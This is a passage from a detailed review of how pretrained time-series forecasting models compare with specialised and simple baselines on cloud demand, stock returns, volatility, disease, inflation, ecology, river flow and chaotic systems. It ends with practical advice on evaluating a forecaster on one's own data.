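where η sets how quickly the weight responds. With η = 0.5, A = 10 and B = 8, the pretrained model gets a weight of 0.27. Over a long history such a weight changes slowly, so Lee and colleagues compute a second one from recent losses only and then blend the two, again according to past performance. This improved the forecasts of every pretrained model they tried on the standard public datasets. A fixed half-and-half average did poorly, so the weighting matters.

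### Erratic forecasts on spiky demand

Some forecasts on the Huawei data were erratic as well as inaccurate. Toner and colleagues plot three forecasts that Moirai made for one function at consecutive five-minute steps. The first and third look sensible, but the second is chaotic, even though the three contexts are almost identical.

In another example, demand has a clear daily cycle with a tall spike, and the next day roughly repeats it. Chronos, TimesFM and Mamba4Cast missed the cycle entirely. TTM found the rough shape but missed the spike, which is what an operator most needs to prepare for. Both simple baselines forecast the spike. The researchers say that failures like these were common and attribute them to the spikes. They did not test this explanation by removing or smoothing the spikes and running the models again.

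Parts of the set-up could also explain these results. The 43-hour context covers less than two days, so a model has to recognise a daily pattern that has only partly repeated. Seasonal naive does not have this problem because the user tells it the season length. Chronos was further behind at the longer horizons, which went well past the 64 steps on which Amazon trained it. Spikes may also hurt the original Chronos because it caps values at 15 times the average. If a function gets 1 request in most five-minute intervals and 1,000 in one interval a day, the spike enters the network as only 67 requests.

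The choice of functions somewhat favoured the baselines, because repeating the previous day's values works best on functions with a strong daily rhythm. Toner and colleagues kept busy functions and dropped highly random ones because nobody could forecast them. They made these choices before running any model, so they did not pick data to make the pretrained models look bad.

### Models trained on monitoring data

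Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, responded to the poor results on cloud data by training a model for this field. The model, Toto, has 151 million parameters. Monitoring data from Datadog's own systems, such as processor load, memory use and error counts, made up 43% of its training mixture, and the rest was public and synthetic time series.

The researchers also changed the design to handle spikes and sudden shifts. Toto scales each block of 64 values using only that block and the values before it, so the scale follows the series when its level changes. Its forecast is a mixture of Student-t distributions, which give large jumps more probability than normal distributions do. Removing either component worsened the fit to held-out monitoring data.

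*This Time is Different* compares Toto with other models on BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 groups of monitoring series with 350 million values. The scores below are relative to seasonal naive, which scores 1.

| Model | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Toto | 0.617 | 0.375 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.710 | 0.428 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.725 | 0.447 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.726 | 0.451 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.824 | 0.736 |
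| Time-MoE (large) | 0.881 | 0.643 |
| VisionTS | 0.988 | 0.673 |

On monitoring data, Toto's errors were 15% lower than Chronos-Bolt's on MASE and 17% lower on CRPS. On GIFT-Eval, the general benchmark, the gaps were 7% and 10%. Training on monitoring data may explain the wider gap there, but Toto's design was also aimed at such data, and no published comparison separates the two effects. Datadog drew the training data from its live systems and the test data from a separate staging environment, which rules out direct leakage. But both come from one company, so Toto's advantage might be smaller at another.

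Time-MoE did well on the database metrics but poorly on the benchmark as a whole, where its MASE was only 12% better than seasonal naive's and worse than AutoARIMA's.

The BOOM and Huawei results seem to contradict each other. Chronos's error was around two or three times seasonal naive's on the Huawei data, while Chronos-Bolt's was 27% lower than seasonal naive's on BOOM. The difference between Chronos versions is one possible reason, but the results for VisionTS, which was in both tests, suggest another. It was the best pretrained model on the Huawei data and the worst on BOOM, where it scored almost the same as seasonal naive. If VisionTS mostly copies the previous season, then copying works far better on the Huawei functions than on Datadog's metrics, which have less regular cycles than ordinary benchmark series. If an operator's demand today closely follows yesterday's, a general model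 will therefore probably do poorly against seasonal naive and the linear model. Otherwise, Toto or Chronos-Bolt is a reasonable first choice.

### Share returns: what counts as a good forecast

A share's daily excess return is its percentage gain or loss that day, including dividends, minus what a risk-free deposit would have earned. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, collected daily excess returns from 94 countries and regions for 1990 to 2023 and forecast each share's next-day return from its last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns. Their main test covers about 10,000 US shares from 2001 to 2023. The figures here come from the paper's November 2026 revision.

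They score accuracy with the out-of-sample R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared returns)

A model that always forecasts zero has an R² of zero, so a negative R² means the forecasts were worse than assuming no change. Overconfident forecasts are enough to make R² negative. If a share typically moves 2% a day and a model forecasts +1% or −1% at random, the average squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 4 for a forecast of zero, so R² is 1 − 5/4 = −25%.

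An investor may care less about the size of each return than about which shares will do best. Each day, Rahimikia and colleagues therefore rank the shares by forecast, buy the top tenth and sell short the bottom tenth, which means betting on a fall in price. The Sharpe ratio measures the result:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return) ÷ (standard deviation of daily returns)

A year has about 252 trading days, so multiplying a daily Sharpe ratio by √252, or about 15.9, gives the yearly figure. Zero-shot Chronos with 512 days of history had an average daily return of 0.080% with a standard deviation of 0.435%, so its yearly Sharpe ratio was 15.9 × 0.080 ÷ 0.435, or about 2.9.

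These Sharpe ratios would be very high for a real fund, but they are useful for comparing models, not for estimating what an investor could earn. The portfolios ignore trading costs and give small companies the same weight as large ones. Most of the profit comes from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. The strongest conventional model, CatBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, had a Sharpe ratio of 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 among the largest. With trading costs of 0.4%, every strategy in the paper's cost tables lost money.

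### Zero-shot, fine-tuned and trained from scratch

Rahimikia and colleagues ran the public versions of Chronos-T5 and TimesFM zero-shot, fine-tuned them on US returns with the developers' recommended settings, and trained smaller versions of both from random starting weights on the same returns. They repeated the fine-tuning and training for every test year, using only data from earlier years. CatBoost had the same past returns as input.

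| Model | R², 21 days of history | R², 512 days | Sharpe ratio, 21 days | Sharpe ratio, 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.04% | −0.03% | 6.72 | 6.39 |
| Chronos Large, zero-shot | −23.84% | −1.37% | −2.52 | 2.92 |
| Chronos Large, fine-tuned | −2.30% | −1.89% | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| Chronos Small, from scratch | −1.43% | −0.59% | 2.56 | 5.42 |
| TimesFM-2.0, zero-shot | −11.81% | −2.80% | −3.61 | −0.18 |
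| TimesFM-2.0, fine-tuned | −562.05% | −146.79% | −1.67 | −0.73 |
| TimesFM (20 million parameters), from scratch | −16.32% | −14.75% | 1.23 | 3.61 |

No model in the table, including CatBoost, beat a forecast of zero on R². CatBoost still ranked shares well enough to make large profits on paper, because a portfolio of hundreds of shares averages out most of the error in the individual forecasts.

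The zero-shot models did worst with short histories, where their Sharpe ratios were strongly negative. Random rankings would give a ratio near zero, so the models' rankings did contain information, but in reverse order. Rahimikia and colleagues think the models assumed recent gains and losses would continue, while daily returns tend to reverse. An investor could have profited by trading against the forecasts, but only if she had known in advance that the rankings were reversed.

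Fine-tuning did not close the gap. With 21 days of history, it cut Chronos's excess squared error by about 90%, but the portfolio still made nothing. With 512 days, it removed the zero-shot model's useful ranking, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 2.92 to −0.32. The best Sharpe ratio of any fine-tuned version was 0.07.

A 46-million-parameter Chronos trained from scratch with 512 days of history reached a Sharpe ratio of 5.42, much closer to CatBoost's 6.39 than the public 710-million-parameter model came. It also predicted the direction of the return slightly more often than CatBoost (51.36% against 51.16%). When the portfolio weighted companies by size, its Sharpe ratio was 1.04, against 0.32 for CatBoost. Before costs, someone trading mainly large companies might therefore prefer it.

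Besides Chronos and TimesFM, the researchers ran eleven other model families zero-shot, including Chronos-Bolt and Moirai but not Time-MoE. Toto, the monitoring model, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 with 512 days of history, close to CatBoost's, although its R² was −111%. It ranked shares well but got the size of their returns badly wrong. No zero-shot model was good across all history lengths and scores, and an investor could hardly have known in advance to pick Toto, which was trained on server metrics.

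### Five large companies, 20 days ahead

A smaller study looks more favourable to general models. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compares six pretrained models, including Chronos and Chronos-2, with five neural networks trained from scratch. Each model used 512 days of context to forecast the returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta up to 20 trading days ahead. The study calculated each stock's returns both as ordinary percentages and as logarithms, which made ten tasks.

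Pretrained models won eight of the ten tasks. Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 had the best average ranks, and Chronos won one Amazon task. iTransformer, a network trained from scratch, won both Meta tasks.

However, the gains over always forecasting zero were only on the order of 0.1% of the error. Diebold-Mariano tests showed a significant improvement in only two cases, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google. With so many models and tasks, one or two significant results could occur by chance.

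Gains in forecasting daily returns have to be small because so little of a return is predictable. The highest possible R² is the variance of the predictable part of the return divided by the variance of the whole return. If a share moves 2% on a typical day and the predictable part moves 0.2%, the highest possible R² is (0.2 ÷ 2)² = 1%, which is already above most published results for daily returns. A perfect model would then cut the typical error by only half a percent, since √0.99 ≈ 0.995. Any model that reports a 10% improvement on daily returns has probably benefited from leakage or a mistake.

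The two return studies agree more than their headline findings suggest, since zero-shot models did not reliably beat a forecast of zero in either. However, the studies compared these models with different competitors. Rahimikia and colleagues trained CatBoost on as many as 131 million pooled US returns, so it could pick up faint regularities common to thousands of shares. In the five-company study, each competing network was trained on the history of a single company, which is very little data for a neural network. Beating such networks shows that a pretrained model can save the trouble of building one for each share, as concluded by Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, who do not claim that it would make money.

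### Volatility is easier to forecast

Volatility, the size of price movements regardless of direction, is much more predictable than returns because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Banks use volatility forecasts to set risk limits and price options. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) forecasts the realized volatility of 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts 1, 5 and 22 trading days ahead. Realized volatility is the square root of the sum of the day's squared five-minute returns. A share that moves 0.1% in each of the 78 five-minute intervals of a US trading day has a realized volatility of √78 × 0.1%, or about 0.9%.

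The comparison covers nine pretrained models, all used zero-shot, and eight econometric models. It includes two sizes of Chronos-Bolt but not Time-MoE or Chronos-2. The main benchmark is Log-HAR, a regression on the logarithms of average volatility over the last day, week and month. Brini re-estimated it every day on the latest 1,000 days and gave most of the pretrained models the same 1,000 days as context.

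His main score, QLIKE, compares the realized variance (volatility squared) with the forecast variance:

QLIKE = realized ÷ forecast − log(realized ÷ forecast) − 1

QLIKE is zero for a perfect forecast and higher for forecasts that are too low than for those that are too high by the same factor. Forecasting half the true variance gives a loss of 0.31, while forecasting double gives 0.19. This suits risk managers, for whom underestimating variance is the more dangerous mistake. The table gives each model's QLIKE divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets, so a value below 1 means the model did better than Log-HAR.

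| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| HAR (the same regression without logarithms) | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Moirai-MoE | 1.025 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Chronos-Bolt Small | 1.057 | 1.092 | 1.180 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
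| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

TTM, with fewer than a million parameters, was the only pretrained model that beat Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1% to 2%. Six of the nine pretrained models did worse than Log-HAR at every horizon. Chronos-Bolt's loss was about 6% higher than Log-HAR's a day ahead and 18% higher a month ahead.

Chronos-Bolt's main problem was that its forecasts were too low on average, though they followed the ups and downs of volatility well. On mean squared error, which penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low equally, both versions had a slightly lower average error than Log-HAR at all three horizons. The forecasts may have been too low partly because Chronos-Bolt outputs only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. Brini averaged these nine quantiles to get a single forecast, which leaves out the rare, very turbulent days in the upper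 tail.

A simple correction fixes this for the next day's forecast. Brini regressed realized volatility on each model's past forecasts and used the fitted line to correct new ones. At 1 day, the correction lowered Chronos-Bolt Base's QLIKE from 0.209 to 0.193, just below Log-HAR's 0.195 after the same correction. At 5 days, Chronos-Bolt Base improved but still trailed Log-HAR, and at 22 days the correction made every model worse. TTM's lead over Log-HAR also depended on the level of its forecasts, and it disappeared at 1 and 5 days when Brini adjusted every model's level.

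The financial differences between the models are small. Brini imagines an investor who holds more of an asset when its forecast volatility is lower. Before trading costs, using TTM instead of Log-HAR for next-day forecasts was worth about 0.02% of her wealth a year, while using Chronos-Bolt cost her about 0.04%. After bid-ask spreads, Chronos-Bolt Small was worth 0.23% a year more than Log-HAR, slightly more than TTM's 0.21%, because its forecasts moved less from day to day and so caused less trading. The most accurate forecast was not always the most profitable, as with the battery trader in the German power market.

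A bank that already runs Log-HAR gains little by replacing it. Averaging its forecasts with TTM's gave a loss about 2% lower than Log-HAR's at each horizon, and did at least as well as TTM alone.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

Weak signal can explain only some of the poor results. It would explain why every R² on returns is close to zero or negative, and it is consistent with the better results on volatility, which has a strong signal in the same markets. It does not explain why Chronos lost to CatBoost, which found a usable ranking in the same past returns. It also does not apply to the Huawei functions, where the pattern was regular enough for seasonal naive to predict the next day by repeating an earlier one. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for instance by adding a known signal of varying strength to real returns and measuring how strong it must be for each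 model to detect it.

The best evidence on spikes is Datadog's experiment with the parts of Toto's design, which covers only one model and one company's data. Volatility also spikes sharply, yet several general models forecast it reasonably well, so spikes alone probably did not cause the Huawei failures. The short context and the strong daily cycle are at least as plausible as causes. Giving Chronos-Bolt or Chronos-2 a week of history from the public Huawei data would help test this.

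Among the possible obstacles, researchers have tested the shortage of financial training data most thoroughly. Finance makes up about 0.0001% of Time-MoE's training data, and Brini found that it makes up at most about 1% for any pretrained model whose documentation allowed a count. Chronos and TimesFM can learn to rank shares when trained from scratch on returns, so their architecture is not the obstacle.

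Rahimikia and colleagues also trained TimesFM on returns from all 94 countries together with 1.26 billion monthly values for company characteristics such as size and profitability. With 512 days of history, its Sharpe ratio rose from 3.61 to 7.62, above CatBoost's 6.39. Replacing the company data with the same amount of artificial data, from a generator like the one used for Chronos, gave comparable gains. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding more, and more varied, series to the real returns, whatever those series describe. By contrast, training CatBoost on global instead of US returns lowered its Sharpe ratio by 1.72.

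It is still unclear why fine-tuning failed where training from scratch worked, since both used the same returns. The recommended settings are a more likely cause than a lack of data. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin suggest that a small dataset cannot move a model far from its pretrained state without overfitting, which could be true for one company's history but is a poor explanation for a dataset of up to 131 million returns. In the Chronos paper, fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps, and if Rahimikia and colleagues used the same number, the model trained on only a small part of the returns. They did not report trying longer fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned Chronos was also about 15 times the size of the one trained from scratch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The result gives investors a reason to be cautious about the default settings.

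Across these studies, how well a general model compares clearly depends on the strength of its rivals. Brini also trained two neural networks and a set of decision trees separately on each asset's last 1,000 days. All three had a higher loss than Log-HAR at every horizon, by 5% to 17% a day ahead, and all three trailed TTM. Beating networks of this kind, as a general model did in the five-company study, is therefore an easy test. The methods that were harder to beat were a three-input regression designed for volatility, a tree model trained on millions of pooled returns and, for a cloud function with a steady daily pattern, a forecast that repeated the previous day's demand.

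## Disease, inflation, ecosystems and rivers

Ansari and colleagues added case studies from public health, economics, ecology and hydrology to an extended version of their original report on Chronos-2. Amazon, which makes the model, ran all four, though the team included Pablo Guerron, an economist at Boston College, and Markus Reichstein of the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry. Results in the finance and cloud demand tests depended heavily on how strong the competing models were, so it matters who built them here. Amazon used existing forecasts from outside specialists as the competition for disease and rivers, but fitted the competing models for inflation and ecosystems itself.

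| Field | Data | Main rival | Who produced the rival's forecasts | Result for zero-shot Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | respiratory illness, 31 countries | official European ensemble | outside teams | level at one week, better beyond |
| Inflation | 110 German product groups | AutoETS, AutoARIMA | Amazon | level alone, better in groups |
| Ecosystems | carbon and energy fluxes, 65 sites | XGBoost | Amazon | better |
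| Rivers | flow in 1,582 German catchments | LSTM ensemble | outside researchers | clearly worse |

### Respiratory illness in 31 countries

Research teams across Europe send forecasts of respiratory illness to RespiCast, a platform run by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. RespiCast combines them into one forecast, the Hub-Ensemble. Some of the contributing models are statistical, and others are mechanistic, meaning they simulate how people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered.

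Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with this ensemble on acute respiratory infections and on influenza-like illness, a narrower category with symptoms such as fever. They used 67 forecast dates from October 2024 to January 2026 and gave Chronos-2 only past case rates. Health agencies revise recent counts as late reports arrive, so they gave the model the figures available on each date, as RespiCast's rules require.

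The measure was the weighted interval score, which is standard in epidemic forecasting. For a single range, the score is

interval score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance of the true value outside the range

where α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside, 0.2 for an 80% range. Suppose the 80% range is 200 to 500 cases per 100,000 people. If the true rate is 400, the score is 300. If it is 600, the score is 300 + 10 × 100 = 1,300. A forecaster therefore does best with a range that is narrow but honest. The weighted interval score averages several such ranges and the error of the median, and with the usual weights it equals twice the average quantile loss.

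Chronos-2 forecast about as well as the Hub-Ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. Its forecasts improved further when it used group attention to forecast all the countries together. Leakage is unlikely to explain these results, because none of the 23 real datasets used to train the model is a collection of disease data.

The lead is less certain than the reported significance (p < 0.001) suggests. One influenza wave reaches many countries at about the same time and affects several forecasts in a row, so the forecasts are far from independent. The test period covers one full winter and the first part of a second.

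The main results are also medians over all dates, including the summer, when there is little influenza to forecast. Planners care most about the weeks of fast growth. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on artificial exponentials, its forecasts rose only about half as fast as the true series. A health agency should score the weeks of fast growth separately before relying on the model.

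Ansari and colleagues recommend adding Chronos-2 to existing ensembles, not replacing mechanistic models with it. This fits the evidence on electricity prices, where the average of a general and a specialised forecast was more accurate than either. Mechanistic models can also estimate the effects of changes such as school closures, which Chronos-2 cannot do from past case rates.

### German consumer prices

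Central banks forecast inflation from monthly data, so models have few observations to learn from, and simple statistical methods are hard to beat. Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of the German consumer price index, each a narrow group of products, 3 and 12 months ahead. They repeated the forecasts once a year from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the price surge after the pandemic.

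The comparison models were AutoARIMA, AutoETS, a version of the Theta method (a simple statistical forecaster) and a Bayesian vector autoregression. The Bayesian model forecasts each component from the past of all the components in its division, and pulls most of the links between them towards zero unless the data clearly support them. AutoETS performed best of the four.

Chronos-2 did about as well as the statistical methods when it forecast each component alone. When it forecast related components together, such as everything under "Food and non-alcoholic beverages", it had a lower error than AutoETS and AutoARIMA in most cases at both horizons. The differences were statistically significant, but Ansari and colleagues describe the margins between methods as tight.

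The paper plots each error relative to seasonal naive, an easy baseline to beat when prices keep rising. If prices are 8% higher than a year ago, repeating last year's figure misses by 8%, while a 3-month forecast that repeats last month's figure misses by only about 2%. The comparison with AutoETS is therefore more informative. It covers about 550 component-year pairs at each horizon, but energy costs pushed up many components at once in 2022, so the five years of data contain much less independent evidence than 550 unrelated pairs would. Ansari and colleagues themselves advise users with short monthly series to compare Chronos-2 with statistical methods first.

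A central bank also needs its forecasts for the components to agree with its forecast for prices overall. Ansari and colleagues tested this kind of agreement on Australian tourism, where regional figures should add up to the national total, but not on inflation. They measured the gap between a direct forecast of each total and the sum of the forecasts for its parts. On 89 quarterly series, the average gap was 3.8% when Chronos-2 forecast every series alone and 2.0% when it forecast them together. On 555 monthly series, the gap fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Forecasting only the parts and adding them up removes the gap. With that method, Chronos-2 also beat a neural network designed for such hierarchies and trained on each dataset.

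### Carbon and energy between land and air

Ecologists measure how an ecosystem exchanges gas and heat with the air by mounting fast sensors on a tower to record upward and downward gusts and what each one carries. The ecosystem study covers three of these flows, or fluxes: net carbon dioxide exchange, the energy that leaves as evaporated water, and the heat that warms the air directly. The data come from FLUXNET, a global collection of tower measurements, and the main test covers 65 sites from June to August 2020.

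Chronos-2 received each site's past fluxes and three weather covariates (air temperature, sunlight and the dryness of the air), including the covariates' values for the forecast period. The baseline was XGBoost, a decision-tree method similar to CatBoost. The team trained one XGBoost model on all the sites and a separate one for each site, using all the data from before the test period.

Chronos-2 had the lowest errors on all three fluxes, without any training on them. It did clearly worse without the weather covariates, so it was using them and not just repeating the previous year. Its forecasts also made physical sense. For example, it predicted more evaporation on days with strong sunlight.

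The strength of the XGBoost baseline is less clear. Ansari and colleagues describe XGBoost as a standard method in this field, but the field mostly uses it to fill gaps in past records, not to forecast. They do not say whether it received recent fluxes as well as the weather. If it received only the weather, it would predict the same carbon uptake for a meadow whether or not a farmer had mowed it the week before, while Chronos-2 could distinguish the two cases using recent measurements. An XGBoost model that also received lagged fluxes would be a harder test.

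The team also kept only sites with continuous, high-quality records. Many towers have long gaps in their data. Chronos-2 accepts missing values, but the study does not measure how much they reduce its accuracy.

### River flow in 1,582 catchments

The river study is the clearest case of a specialised model performing best. The task is to estimate a river's daily flow from the weather over its catchment, the area of land that drains into the river above a given point. The CAMELS-DE dataset covers 1,582 German catchments.

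Hydrologists score such models with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the observed flows and their mean)

A perfect model has a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 1, and one that always predicts the river's average flow has an NSE of 0. Suppose the flows on four days are 10, 20, 60 and 30 cubic metres per second, with a mean of 30, and a model predicts 15, 20, 45 and 30. The squared errors add up to 250 and the squared differences from the mean to 1,400, so the NSE is 1 − 250 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.82. The flood day accounts for 225 of the 250, so the score mostly reflects how well a model predicts high flows.

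Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with two specialised models:

- HBV, a simplified physical model from the 1970s, which hydrologists calibrate separately for each catchment. It keeps a running account of the water held as snow, in the soil and underground.
- An ensemble of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), neural networks that carry a memory from one day to the next. Researchers trained it on all the catchments together, with the weather and fixed attributes such as soil texture and elevation as inputs.

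Both were fitted to data from 1970 to 1999, and the test year was 2000.

| Model | Fitted to these rivers | Weather for 2000 supplied | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, past flow only | no | no | 0.15 |
| Chronos-2 with weather | no | yes | 0.68 |
| LSTM ensemble | yes | yes | 0.90 |
| Chronos-2 with weather, fine-tuned | yes | yes | level with the LSTM ensemble |

The increase from 0.15 to 0.68 is the largest benefit from covariates in any of the four studies. It is impressive because the model had to infer from each river's own record how it responds to rain. But a score of 0.68 leaves 32% of the variation unexplained, while the LSTM ensemble's 0.90 leaves 10%, so zero-shot Chronos-2 had about three times the ensemble's squared error in a typical catchment. It also scored lower than HBV.

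Slow processes may explain part of the shortfall. Snow that falls in December can reach the river in April, but Chronos-2 handles delays best up to about 30 steps, which is a month in daily data. HBV tracks the snow explicitly, and an LSTM can learn to retain information about it. Chronos-2 also cannot take soil type or elevation as an input.

After fine-tuning, a single Chronos-2 model matched the ensemble across the whole range of catchments, not only at the median, and its forecast ranges became narrower. The team trained it on the same three decades of data as the competing models for 10,000 steps, ten times as many as in the original Chronos paper. The fine-tuning used up to 17 million daily values from more than 1,500 rivers. A water company with one gauge has about 11,000 values for the same period, and this study does not show how much fine-tuning on that amount of data would help.

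The two models that tied also had different information. Chronos-2 received each river's past flow, up to its limit of 8,192 days (about 22 years), while the LSTM ensemble used the weather and the fixed attributes. The past flow gives Chronos-2 a record of how each river behaves, but recording it requires a gauge, so the model doesn't help with the many rivers that nobody measures. Ansari and colleagues name such rivers as a goal for later versions.

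### The weather in the forecast window

Ansari and colleagues do not state whether the weather they supplied for the year 2000 was observed or forecast. It was almost certainly observed, because CAMELS-DE is a historical record and nobody can forecast daily rain a year ahead. The ecosystem study also uses measured weather. The comparison between the river models is fair because HBV and the LSTM ensemble received the weather too. But hydrologists call this kind of exercise a simulation, since it estimates what the river did given the rain that fell.

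Engineers can use a simulation to fill a gap in an old flow record or to estimate how a river would behave in a year with 20% less rain. Someone forecasting next week's flow has only a weather forecast, and errors in the predicted rain carry over into the predicted flow, so a flood agency should not expect an accuracy of either 0.68 or 0.90.

The ranking could also change at short horizons, because Chronos-2, unlike this LSTM ensemble, receives yesterday's flow, which is a strong guide to tomorrow's. In the 14-hour test on the Delaware River, for example, Chronos-2 had about the same average error as a small linear model fitted to the river, without any weather data.

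If the past covariate is measured rain and the future covariate is forecast rain, Chronos-2 will treat the forecast as a measurement, and its predicted range for river flow will probably be too narrow. It is better to supply archived rain forecasts for the past as well, so that the model can infer how flow has related to forecasts, including inaccurate ones. Power traders do the same when they pair past prices with past wind forecasts.

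None of the four studies includes Time-MoE. It would have been at a severe disadvantage in the river study because it takes no covariates and would have had to forecast from past flow alone. Chronos-2 scored 0.15 when it was limited in the same way. The comparison would be fairer for respiratory illness, where Chronos-2 also worked without weather or other outside data. Time-MoE's training data include influenza records from the United States, so European data would make a cleaner test than American data.

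### Chaotic systems

Outside researchers have tested the original Chronos on physical systems, with much worse results. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, set up a benchmark in which a referee scores every model on hidden test data. The first two datasets are artificial and chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting point grow until the future becomes unpredictable. One is the Lorenz system, three linked equations:

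dx/dt = 10 × (y − x)
dy/dt = 28x − xz − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3) × z

The other, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, describes a wave pattern along a line, recorded at 1,024 points.

Each model receives twelve scores for short and long forecasts, noisy data, scarce data and changed parameters. Most have the form

score = 100 × (1 − size of the error ÷ size of the true values)

so 100 is perfect and a forecast of zero everywhere scores 0. No score can fall below −100. The table gives the averages.

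| Model | Lorenz | Kuramoto-Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 64.5 (LSTM) | 18.9 (reservoir computer) |
| Sundial, zero-shot | 45.3 | −0.6 |
| TabPFN-TS, zero-shot | 28.8 | −2.5 |
| Predicting the average | −4.7 | −3.0 |
| Chronos-T5 Base, zero-shot | −7.3 | −23.0 |
| Moirai-MoE, zero-shot | −12.1 | −93.8 |

A reservoir computer is a network with fixed random connections in which only the output layer is trained. It predicted the first stretch of both systems almost perfectly, scoring above 99. Chronos scored 35 and 38 on the same tasks, and on Lorenz it did worse than predicting the average, which scored 52.

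The set-up explains some of this. Chronos forecast each variable separately, although the variables in these equations depend on one another. The forecasts ran for 1,000 steps, while Amazon trained the model on horizons of 64 steps. The trained models also had up to eight hours of tuning per task that Chronos did not have.

Two of the twelve tasks do not suit a forecasting model because they require removing noise from a record of 10,000 steps. Wyder and colleagues gave Chronos the first 10 steps and had it forecast the rest, while the trained models could work from the whole record. On Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, Chronos scored −100, the minimum, on both tasks. Without them, its average would be about −8 and the reservoir computer's about 6, a much smaller gap.

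The long-range scores on Lorenz also penalise flat forecasts, because they compare how often each range of values occurs in the forecast and in the true series. When the future is unpredictable, the median forecast flattens out and almost all its values fall in the same range. Predicting the average scores about −91 on these tasks and Chronos scored between −85 and −88, so its long forecasts were probably close to flat lines. Individual sampled paths, which Chronos-T5 can also produce, might have scored better.

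Like Chronos, Sundial and TabPFN-TS were not trained on the Lorenz data, but they did far better on it. Sundial beat most of the models that were trained on it. Panda did poorly on Lorenz, averaging −59.6, although it was pretrained only on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems.

### Earthquake waves

Many of the same researchers built a second benchmark from seismic data. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scored models on the same twelve tasks for each of two datasets. The first contains simulated earthquake waves at 2,048 sensors around the globe. The second contains real measurements from a fibre-optic cable off the coast that acts as 3,000 vibration sensors.

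Chronos-T5 Base scored −100 on all twelve tasks in the global dataset and averaged −87 on the fibre-optic data. The −100 scores may not measure accuracy, because a model that fails to produce a forecast also scores −100. All six pretrained models scored −100 on every global task, and six different designs are unlikely to have all made the worst possible forecast every time. At least one of them, a language model adapted to forecasting, ran out of time.

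The trained models also did poorly. Only two of the twelve beat a forecast of zero on average on the global data, and only two did on the fibre-optic data. The best average on each dataset was about 13. These results are therefore poor evidence that a specialised model would serve a seismologist better than Chronos.

Sundial made the best short-range forecasts on the fibre-optic data without being trained on it. It scored 50 on the clean data, while Chronos did badly on the same signals. Yermakov and colleagues did not test Chronos-2, which could in principle combine neighbouring sensors through group attention. But with 3,000 sensors, a user would have to split the cable into sections, because Amazon has seen benefits from joint forecasting only up to about 256 series.

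## Fine-tuning a model and testing it on your own series

In the published studies, the best model varied with the market, the competing models and how much history each model received. Anyone choosing a forecaster therefore has to compare models on their own series. The factory manager, for example, wants to know whether Chronos-2 can replace the specialised electricity-price model she would otherwise have to build.

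### Fix the decision, the horizon and the score

Suppose her furnace runs six hours a day, and at 10:00 on Monday she has to choose which hours it will run on Tuesday. The horizon is then Tuesday's 24 hourly prices, and a model may use only what she knows when she chooses.

The score should also fit the decision. Suppose the furnace uses 10 megawatt-hours in each hour. If the six hours with the lowest forecast prices turn out to average 42 euros per megawatt-hour, and the six cheapest hours of the day average 39, the forecast's mistakes cost her 3 × 60 = 180 euros. This measure is noisy because it depends only on which hours are chosen, so she should also calculate the MAE.

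She should choose the main score before she runs any model. Euros, MAE, squared error and quantile loss often rank models differently, so if she checks all four afterwards, she can usually find one on which the model she prefers does best.

### Hold out a period that the models cannot have trained on

Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so by December 2026 the manager has a full year of prices that cannot have been in its training data. She can split her data into three parts.

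| Period | Use |
|---|---|
| Up to August 2025 | fitting the competing models, and fine-tuning |
| September to November 2025 | choosing settings (the validation period) |
| December 2025 to November 2026 | the test |

A full year of test data covers every season, but a model released in the summer of 2026 has only a few months of data that could not have been in its training set. Any comparison with other models should use only those months.

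She then makes one forecast for each of the 365 days in the test year, using only the data she would have had that morning. If an agency later revises its figures, as health agencies do, she needs archived copies of the data as they stood on each date.

The competing models should also get new data as the year goes on, as they did when Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2. The manager can refit a small regression every day and a neural network every month, but she should not change any other settings once the test begins.

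### Choose rivals that are hard to beat

The comparison needs at least four rivals.

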